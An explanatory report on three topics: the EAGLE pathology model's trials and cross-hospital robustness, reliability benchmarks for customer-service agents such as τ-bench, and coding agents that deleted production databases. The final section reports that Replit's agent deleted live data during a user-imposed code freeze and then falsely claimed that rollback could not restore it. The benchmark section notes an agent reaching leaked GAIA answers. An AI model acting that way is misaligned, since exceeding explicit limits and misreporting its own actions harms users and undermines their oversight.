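In a silent trial, a model runs on live cases but nobody uses its results to treat patients. Campanella and colleagues ran one at Memorial Sloan Kettering from May to August 2024, with 197 primary tumors. Every hour, software checked for newly scanned slides from patients due for genetic testing and sent the slides to EAGLE. The median result was ready 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the sample, compared with 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. EAGLE's AUC was 0.890, close to its AUC on older slides.

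The proposed workflow uses two thresholds. The laboratory treats a patient as negative if EAGLE's score is below the lower threshold and as positive if it is above the upper one. Only patients with scores in between get the rapid test. A positive patient still needs sequencing before treatment, because EAGLE doesn't identify which EGFR mutation is present and different mutations need different drugs.

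The researchers chose three pairs of thresholds using earlier slides. In the trial, the strictest pair would have avoided 18% of rapid tests and the loosest 43%. With EAGLE and the loosest pair, 96.3% of negative results were correct, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier patients. The confidence interval for the 96.3% figure runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the trial is too small to establish that the new workflow is as accurate as the old one, although Campanella and colleagues conclude that it is.

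A silent trial also can't show what doctors would do with the results, because nobody acts on them. A doctor who gets a negative result within an hour might start chemotherapy before the sequencing is finished, or might distrust the model and order the rapid test anyway. The laboratory could have skipped 43% of the tests but skipped none, so the trial didn't measure how much tissue the tool would save or how many more patients would get a sequencing result.

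The patients who most need EAGLE are those with too little tissue for sequencing. They are also the hardest to include in such a trial, because researchers can check EAGLE's answer only when sequencing succeeds. EAGLE tended to be less accurate on smaller samples, so its accuracy for these patients may be lower than the trial suggests.

The trial took place at the hospital that supplied EAGLE's training slides, so it tested the model on new patients but not on slides stained by another laboratory.

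### What the errors would mean for 1,000 patients

Rakaee and colleagues applied the two-threshold method at Dana-Farber, with new thresholds of 0.03 and 0.95. It would have avoided 57% of rapid tests. The combined workflow had a sensitivity of 84%, meaning that it found 84% of the patients with a mutation, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly cleared 99% of those without one. The rapid test alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 99.3% at Memorial Sloan Kettering. For 1,000 patients, 250 of whom have a mutation, these rates imply roughly the following:

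| | Rapid tests used | Mutations found | Mutations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for everyone | 1,000 | 230 | 20 | 5 |
| EAGLE, with the rapid test for unclear cases | 430 | 210 | 40 | 8 |

EAGLE would save 570 rapid tests but miss about 20 more mutations. The two rows come from different hospitals, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. The rapid test might have missed more mutations at Dana-Farber, where many patients had uncommon ones. But Rakaee and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same patients they report results on, which tends to make results look better than they would for new patients.

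A missed mutation does no harm if the doctor waits for sequencing and there is enough tissue for it. But if the doctor starts treatment based on the negative result, the patient gets chemotherapy or immunotherapy when a targeted drug would have been better. Missing 20 more mutations is a serious drawback if doctors act on negative results, but it could be acceptable if most of the tissue saved leads to successful sequencing.

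With the same sensitivity and specificity, negative results would also be less reliable in a hospital where more patients have mutations. In the example above, about 5% of EAGLE's negative results are wrong. In a group of 1,000 patients where 63% had a mutation, the share among Dana-Farber's Asian patients, the workflow would miss 101 of 630 mutations and correctly clear 366 patients, so 22% of negative results would be wrong. This assumes that sensitivity stays at 84%, which is optimistic given the lower AUC among those patients.

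### How a hospital leaves its mark

Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and use different scanners. A foundation model learns whatever patterns recur in its training images, so its features encode these differences as well as the biology.

This becomes dangerous when the hospital and the diagnosis are linked in the data used to train the classifier. Suppose Hospital A supplies 90 cancerous patches and 10 normal ones, while Hospital B supplies the reverse. A classifier that labels every patch with Hospital A's shade of pink as cancer, and every other patch as normal, is right 90% of the time. If Hospital A later sends 90 normal patches and 10 cancerous ones, the same classifier is right on only 10% of them.

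BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a real error of this kind, in which a model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. EAGLE could not have learned to tell hospitals apart this way during its final training, because all the slides came from one hospital. But that training also did not expose it to other laboratories' stains.

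de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly the features reflect where a slide came from. They took 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centers and trained simple classifiers on the features of ten foundation models. With features from Prov-GigaPath, the model EAGLE started from, a classifier named the right center for 93% of patches and the right cancer type for only 71%.

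A model can contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. More worryingly, the hospital seems to have influenced the mistakes of a classifier based on a model called Phikon-v2. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer type, the most similar patches of that wrong type came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time. If the hospital had no influence, this would happen about 20% of the time.

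### The robustness index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, turned this approach into a public benchmark called PathoROB, which they first released in 2025. It covers 28 kinds of tissue from 34 medical centers. Its main measure, the robustness index, takes each patch and finds its nearest neighbors, the patches with the most similar features. It then compares two kinds of neighbor:

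robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbors that share the patch's biology but come from another hospital, and OS is the number that come from the same hospital but differ in biology. The index ignores neighbors that match the patch in both respects or in neither. A score of 1 means that all the counted neighbors match the patch in biology, and 0 means that they all match it in hospital.

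Suppose that two models each find the ten nearest neighbors of a tumor patch from Hospital A:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor, Hospital A (ignored) | 6 | 6 |
| Tumor, Hospital B (SO) | 3 | 1 |
| Normal, Hospital A (OS) | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness index | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In practice, the index sums these counts over all patches before dividing. An earlier version by de Jong and colleagues instead divided the number of neighbors with the same biology by the number from the same center, which would give 9/7 (1.29) for Model 1 and 7/9 (0.78) for Model 2. Only one of the ten foundation models, Virchow2, scored above 1 on that earlier version.

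*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 foundation models. These are averages over several datasets, and a model can do much worse on one of them. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), Prov-GigaPath averaged 0.62 but scored 0.38 on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. Phikon-v2 averaged 0.47 and scored 0.02 on Camelyon.

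The index is better for ranking models than for estimating how many patches are at risk. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that a patch has no effect on the score if all its neighbors are of the ignored kinds. On Camelyon, only 14% of patches counted toward Prov-GigaPath's score. They therefore propose a measure that covers every patch, comparing its distance to the closest patches with the same biology from other hospitals with its distance to the closest patches with different biology from the same hospital. The patches from the same hospital were closer for 47% of patches with Prov-GigaPath, 13% with Virchow2 and 99% with a model called Hibou-L. The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order.

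A low index is a warning about a foundation model, but some tools built on the model may still work. EAGLE performed fairly well despite Prov-GigaPath's mediocre score, perhaps because its developers retrained the features for the task.

Larger models don't reliably have a higher index. PANDA-PLUS-Bench cites a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. But Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that mid-sized models withstood changes to the images at least as well as larger ones. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* likewise reports no clear link with the number of parameters. More varied training data could plausibly explain why some models do better, but models differ in too many ways to be sure.

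### Removing the mark

The oldest remedy is stain normalization, in which software recolors each image to match a reference. This is simple but may leave traces of the original color. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) compared two common methods and found that after one of them, Reinhard normalization, models still relied heavily on the remaining color differences between hospitals. Recoloring also does little about differences in sharpness or image compression between scanners.

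Feature correction adjusts the numbers that the foundation model produces rather than the image itself, for example by giving every hospital's features the same average. But hospitals also treat different patients. If one hospital sees more advanced cancers, forcing its average to match the others removes a real medical difference along with the difference in staining.

Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced errors without retraining the foundation model. Combining stain normalization with feature correction still did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between medical centers.

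Developers can also train the small classifier to resist technical differences. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) did this with 27,042 slides and eight foundation models, and reports substantially better robustness as well as higher accuracy. But developers have to repeat the work for every new task.

The largest gains in the index have come from retraining the foundation model itself. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents an open method, SPECTRA, with similar results. SPECTRA's developers used a public set of tissue samples stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. They trained each model to give similar features to the same spot of tissue under two different conditions,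 and different features to other spots under the second condition. Recognizing the stain or scanner doesn't help the model pick out the matching spot, because the other spots share the same stain and scanner.

| Foundation model | Index before | After Waiv's method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | not tested |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
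| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The hospitals in Waiv's Camelyon test were not involved in the retraining, so the method seems to work for new laboratories too. But outside developers can't easily reproduce the method, because as of September 2026 the company had not published how it works. SPECTRA's scores may be slightly inflated, because its developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep.

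Scores on medical tasks improved much less than the index did. On a set of 63 tasks, such as grading tumors and predicting survival, Filiot and colleagues raised the average score from 54.9 to 56.6. This is still encouraging, since some useful information might have been lost. But SPECTRA made the calibration of several models worse, which is a practical concern for any workflow that depends on fixed thresholds.

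### Testing at each hospital

No remedy removes the problem entirely, so a hospital needs to test a model on its own slides before using it. In this process, called local validation, the hospital runs the model on slides from past patients whose genetic results it already has, checks the accuracy, and sets its own thresholds.

Checking the AUC alone is not enough, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner halved every EAGLE score, the AUC would not change. But one patient's score could fall from 0.06 to 0.03, which is below the loosest lower threshold in the silent trial (0.038), and the laboratory would then skip the rapid test.

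EAGLE had a milder problem at Mount Sinai. Its AUC was almost the same on all three scanners, but its scores for the same slides had a correlation of only 0.83 between the Philips scanner and each of the other two. A hospital that replaces its scanner should therefore recheck its thresholds, even if the model hasn't changed.

Local slides can also improve a model. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found, in tests on soft tissue tumors, that foundation models performed particularly well on new stains when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

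Measuring how many mutations a model misses takes far more slides. If a hospital tests EAGLE on 200 past patients and a quarter of them have a mutation, it has only 50 cases for estimating sensitivity. An observed sensitivity of 84% would then have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 830 patients, or nearly seven years of records at a hospital that tests ten patients a month. Smaller hospitals could pool their slides, but the combined result would be a poor estimate for any hospital whose stains or scanner differ from the rest.

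## Customer-service agents that succeed once and fail the next time

A clinician, lawyer or pathologist can check a model's output before acting on it. A company that lets an AI agent deal with its customers usually gives up that check, so a wrong answer or refund takes effect immediately.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, even after traveling. Its actual policy ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that the customer should have checked its advice elsewhere. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defense, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay damages.

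New York City's government ran a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testing before launch could have exposed the problem, for example by showing that the chatbot gave people different answers to the same question. This is a guess, because they didn't test the chatbot. A system that gives everyone the same wrong answer would also pass a consistency test.

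A single conversation also can't show how often a chatbot goes wrong. Another customer might have asked Air Canada's chatbot the same question and received the right answer. To measure how often a chatbot fails, researchers have to repeat the same request many times, usually with simulated customers.

### A simulated shop and a simulated airline

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. The agent plays an employee of an online shop or an airline, and receives a written policy and software tools for looking up and changing records. The shop's database contains 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and the airline's contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer by following written instructions that the agent can't see.

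In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent should return the bottle for a $54.04 refund and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

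When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, regardless of how it phrased its messages or which records it looked up.

This scoring is quick and needs no human judgment, but it only works if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely passed for ambiguous instructions. Passing also doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. An agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules but leaves the database in the correct state.

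### The first results

The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. In the shop, the chance that it would succeed in all eight attempts at the same task, called pass^8, was below 25%.

If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.612⁸). The agent's failures were therefore concentrated in the harder tasks, but there must also have been many tasks that it passed on some attempts and failed on others.

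The simulated customer contributed to this variation. Yao and colleagues turned off random sampling for the agent but left it on for the customer, who phrased the same request differently each time. The results therefore measure how well the agent handles different conversations about the same problem. This is closer to what a company needs to know than whether the agent responds the same way to identical messages.

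The researchers also read 40 failed conversations from the shop. Faulty instructions to the customer caused four of the failures. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp for a customer who wanted a dimmer one. In 25% it made a wrong decision. For example, the exchange tool works only once per order, and the policy required the agent to collect all the items before using it. The agent exchanged one item and then could not exchange the second. In 19% it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

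Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt to find out how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there required little more than common sense. At the airline, where baggage allowances depend on cabin class and membership level, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can therefore appear to follow the rules until it meets one that common sense wouldn't suggest. Air Canada's ban on claiming the discount after travel may have been a rule of this kind.

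### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues (2025), whom Rabanser and colleagues cite, later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks describes the kinds of error. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the policy, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

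These errors made agents look worse than they were. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, succeeded in 51.6% of attempts across all 50 tasks (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). The two figures imply a success rate of about 34% on the flawed tasks. Some of those tasks may also have been harder, so the errors may not explain the whole difference.

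The errors also distorted the model's calibration score, which was 0.68 on all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the sound ones, where 1 is perfect. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Consistency did not reliably improve when Rabanser and colleagues removed the flawed tasks. This makes sense because an agent that correctly refuses a cancellation every time is perfectly consistent, even if every refusal counts as a failure because the answer key is wrong.

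Other mistakes can make agents look better than they are. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard* stopped using one setup because the worked examples it gave the agent included test tasks. Princeton researchers also found leaks in GAIA, the set of web-browsing and file-handling tasks they used alongside τ-bench. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, the agent could open a folder containing the answers, and in many cases it went straight to a website that had published them. The researchers fixed both problems before producing their final results.

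### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues presented those results at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with twelve metrics. Higher scores are better on every metric, and the maximum is 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
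| | Mix of actions | Repeated runs use the same types of action |
| | Order of actions | Repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
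| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule |
| | Harm | Violations are mild when they occur |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks. The protocol called for five runs of each task under normal conditions. For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the environment test, the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as writing a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

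In the fault test, software interfered with 20% of the agent's tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts and server errors. In the paper's code outline, the same software then tries up to three times to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls. Most models scored close to 1 on this test, but if the experiment followed the outline, those scores are weak evidence that the models would cope with a serious outage.

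### Three of the formulas

Outcome consistency depends on the share of runs that succeed on each task. If this share is p̂, the score for the task is

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The result is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

The Brier score compares the agent's confidence c, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, with the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

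Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident of success on a task loses only 0.01 if it succeeds but 0.81 if it fails. The score therefore rewards both calibration and discrimination.

Safety combines how often an agent breaks the rules with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm score)

Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each offending run, with severity rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compliance is 0.936 and the harm score is 0.400, so safety is 1 − (1 − 0.936) × (1 − 0.400), or about 0.96.

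The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs and none in the others would still have a safety score of 0.99.

### Why a few runs flatter an agent

Suppose that an agent has an 80% chance of success each time it attempts a certain refund. Its true outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Researchers who run the task five times will usually get a different value:

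| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 41.6% | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 25.6% | 0.04 |

The average of these scores, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.488. The agent looks more consistent than it is because five runs will sometimes all succeed by luck. In general, with k runs the average score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/k

so the bias disappears only as the number of runs grows. Even an agent that succeeds half the time at random, whose true score is 0, would average 0.2 over five runs.

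The Princeton researchers chose this version because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed rather than estimate what would happen in others. An operator deciding whether to deploy an agent cares about future runs, so the lower figure is more useful. The bias matters less for comparing agents. With five runs, it shrinks every agent's expected distance from a perfect score by 20%, so the expected ranking stays the same.

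The published scores may be more flattering than this. The dashboard gives three models success rates of 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5% on the airline tasks. These rates match 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78, the total for three runs of each task. Five runs of each would total 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives any of these rates. With three runs, the agent in the refund example would average 0.573.

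An earlier version of the metric had the opposite problem, because a mistake in the formula gave a task a score of 0 unless all its runs had the same result. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. The old scores still show the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. For GPT-5.2 at the high reasoning setting, Princeton lists an old score of 0.538, so its five runs agreed on 14 of the 26 airline tasks. On the other 12, the agent resolved the customer's problem in some runs but not in others.

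### What improved

The following table combines figures for GPT-5.5 with those from three pages of Princeton's dashboard: *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for GAIA, *Benchmark*. Claude 3 Haiku was the oldest model in the study and a small one, so comparing the two OpenAI models is the fairer test of recent progress.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
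|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline tasks** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

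Rule-following improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did so in about 5% and 6%. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The violations didn't become much milder, though. The harm scores were 0.30, 0.38 and 0.40, so the average violation was between medium and high severity for all three models. These scores don't fit Rabanser and colleagues' description of harm scores as generally high. GPT-5.5's score is very imprecise because it rests on about five runs.

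Calibration improved on both sets of tasks, but probably for different reasons. On the airline tasks, an agent that always reported 90% confidence would have calibration scores of about 0.31, 0.70 and 0.90 at the three models' accuracy levels, almost the same as their actual scores. Most of the gain there could therefore come from agents being right more often, without judging their own work any better. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' observation that all the agents were severely overconfident on these tasks, with only the newer Claude models doing somewhat better.

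On GAIA, the same constant confidence would have produced scores of only 0.23, 0.43 and 0.73. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored much higher, so their confidence was more realistic.

Discrimination rose on the airline tasks but barely changed on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2. A company could use GPT-5.5's confidence to send some doubtful cases to employees, but with a discrimination score of 0.72, it would still miss many failures. The low scores of older models may exaggerate their weakness, because the paper's formula gives no credit when a success and a failure have the same confidence, whereas the usual AUROC gives half credit. An agent that often reports the same confidence can therefore score below 0.5 without doing worse than chance.

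Outcome consistency hardly improved. Going by the scores, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 airline tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The one-task difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for consistency on GAIA mostly because it consistently failed. At its accuracy of 12.9%, the lowest possible score is (2 × 0.129 − 1)², or 0.55, while GPT-5.5 could have scored as low as 0.07 at its own accuracy. GPT-5.5's lower score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that it is worse to rely on, since it sometimes solves tasks that Claude 3 Haiku always failed.

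In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May. *One Success Isn't Reliability* found that Claude Opus 5's results were uneven over repeated runs, which suggests that the problem has continued in later models.

### Is reliability only capability?

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. One might conclude that if models keep getting more capable, they will also become reliable, so reliability doesn't need separate metrics.

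Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that this argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and then do worse when customers word their requests differently.

The dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. The six most accurate of the 15 agents also have the six highest reliability scores, and the correlation between accuracy and reliability across all 15 is about 0.92. This is partly because of how the scores are calculated. The Brier score, for example, penalizes confident failures, so an agent that is always confident gets a better score just by failing less often.

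Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across the agents, while overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales aren't comparable, so the narrower range is weak evidence that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and Claude 3 Haiku already averaged 0.92 on it, which left newer models little room to improve.

The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy is stronger when we look at individual metrics. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while a less accurate agent (54.7%) had a consistency of 0.76 and a more accurate one (68.5%) had 0.84. Accuracy alone can't explain GPT-5.5's lower consistency. But the four most accurate agents all had consistencies of 0.83 or 0.84, which suggests that consistency may eventually come with greater capability.

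The accuracy needed to make the question irrelevant depends on the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. At 99.9%, an airline's agent that handles a million requests a year would still fail 1,000 times. This might be acceptable if the agent assigns the wrong seat, but not if it cancels the wrong passenger's flight.

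They also acknowledge that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% within about three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This forecast is reasonable, but it is not a result of the study.

### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try several approaches may get around an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can drop or reweight any metrics that don't suit their purpose.

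A customer-service agent should reach the same result in identical cases, but it doesn't always have to take the same steps. Two passengers with the same ticket and the same reason for canceling should get the same refund, and an airline that pays only one of them risks complaints and perhaps a lawsuit. It usually doesn't matter whether the agent looks up the flight or the passenger's profile first, but the order does matter for some steps, such as checking a caller's identity before opening the account.

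The overall consistency score does not separate harmless variation from variation that affects people. A third of the score comes from two metrics, one for the mix of actions and one for their order, so an agent can lose points for harmless variation. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order, but neither figure measures how much of the variation affected anybody. Outcome consistency and compliance are more informative for a customer-service agent.

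### Narrow tests and an AI judge

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a small sample of the work that agents do. The customer-service results come from 26 airline tasks, so a single task can change the success rate by almost four percentage points. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one kind of supporting software, and agents might behave differently with other instructions and tools. The results are therefore better evidence of broad patterns, such as the fall in rule violations, than of small differences between models.

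The customers are simulated too, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Yao and colleagues argue that their simulated customers' weaknesses resemble those of real ones. One simulated customer accepted a lamp without checking its features, and real customers can't be expected to know an airline's internal rules. Such similarities make the test more realistic, but don't show that simulated customers make the same mistakes as real ones, or as often. A company could test this by comparing the agent's success rate in simulations with its rate on a sample of real conversations.

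Another weakness of the safety scores is that GPT-4o decided whether an agent had broken a rule. It was given the record of each run and a list of rules, and was instructed to cite specific evidence. A model could check every run for violations that leave no trace in the database, such as skipping an identity check. But Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable, and they leave comparison with human judgments to future work.

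If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of runs that broke no rules, an agent that never broke a rule would score 0.95 for compliance, about the same as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The judge could also miss violations, in which case the true scores would be lower. Errors of this size couldn't explain the improvement from 0.36 to about 0.94, but they would make it impossible to tell which of the newer models follows the rules best.

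An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by having software enforce the rules. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for. An airline could have its booking system calculate the baggage fee instead. Repeated tests would then matter most for decisions that the airline can't reduce to a fixed check, such as interpreting the customer's request.

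## A coding agent that deleted a production database

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's behalf, and a single wrong command can erase a company's records. The severity of such an error depends largely on whether anybody can undo it, and how soon. In July 2025, a coding agent on a platform called Replit deleted the production database (the live data) of an app it was helping to build. In April 2026, another agent did the same to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Both victims eventually got their data back, but PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday without their recent bookings.

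### The Replit incident

Replit lets people build an app by describing it in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. The investor Jason Lemkin used Replit's agent to build an app for members of SaaStr, a community he founded for software entrepreneurs. By SaaStr's account, he had spent nine days and more than 100 hours on the app when the agent deleted its production database.

Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission. On July 18 he posted that it had deleted the database anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces some of the agent's replies. By the count in those replies, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It is unclear what task the agent was working on at the time. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts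 or the full sequence of events.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he tried the rollback and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

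Replit used one database for both testing and live use, so any command the agent ran while developing the app could change or delete real records. Lemkin had assumed that testing used a separate database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV. Replit began separating test and live databases, gave the agent access to its documentation, and added a mode in which users can discuss plans with the agent without risking changes. Replit's *Development and production databases* says that the agent can now read a copy of the live data but can't modify the live database. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. If a change could remove data, Replit flags it and waits for the user's approval.

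This fixes the fault behind the incident for most apps, although the same guide warns that some older ones may still use a single database. The remaining danger is in publishing. For example, if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the column's data disappears. Many of Replit's users can't program, so they may not understand what they are approving.

### What the agent's own account is worth

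Much of what the press reported about the incident came from the agent's messages. The evidence for the main claims differs a lot in quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin reported it and Masad confirmed it |
| Testing and live use shared a database | Lemkin and Replit both say so |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies, but not the full conversation |
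| The agent deleted records of 1,206 executives | The agent's message, which Lemkin later repeated |
| The agent "panicked" when a query returned no data | The agent's messages only |
| Nobody could restore the data | The agent's messages only, and false |

A language model has no reliable access to the process that led it to choose a command. When someone asks why it chose the command, it writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, much as it could for another agent's conversation. People often explain mistakes by saying they panicked, so a model trained on human writing can easily produce the same explanation. Reasoning the agent wrote before acting is somewhat better evidence, because the damage and the user's questions could not have influenced it, but it may not match the real process either.

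The wording of a question can also shape the answer. Lemkin asked the agent to confirm that it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed and elaborated. Its confession adds little to what the question already contained, though it may still be true.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed "months of work", when the project was only nine days old. Its claim about the rollback was a hallucination. The Stack reported that, according to Replit's own introductory guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported Masad's explanation that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. That may explain the wrong answer, but not why the agent presented a guess as fact.

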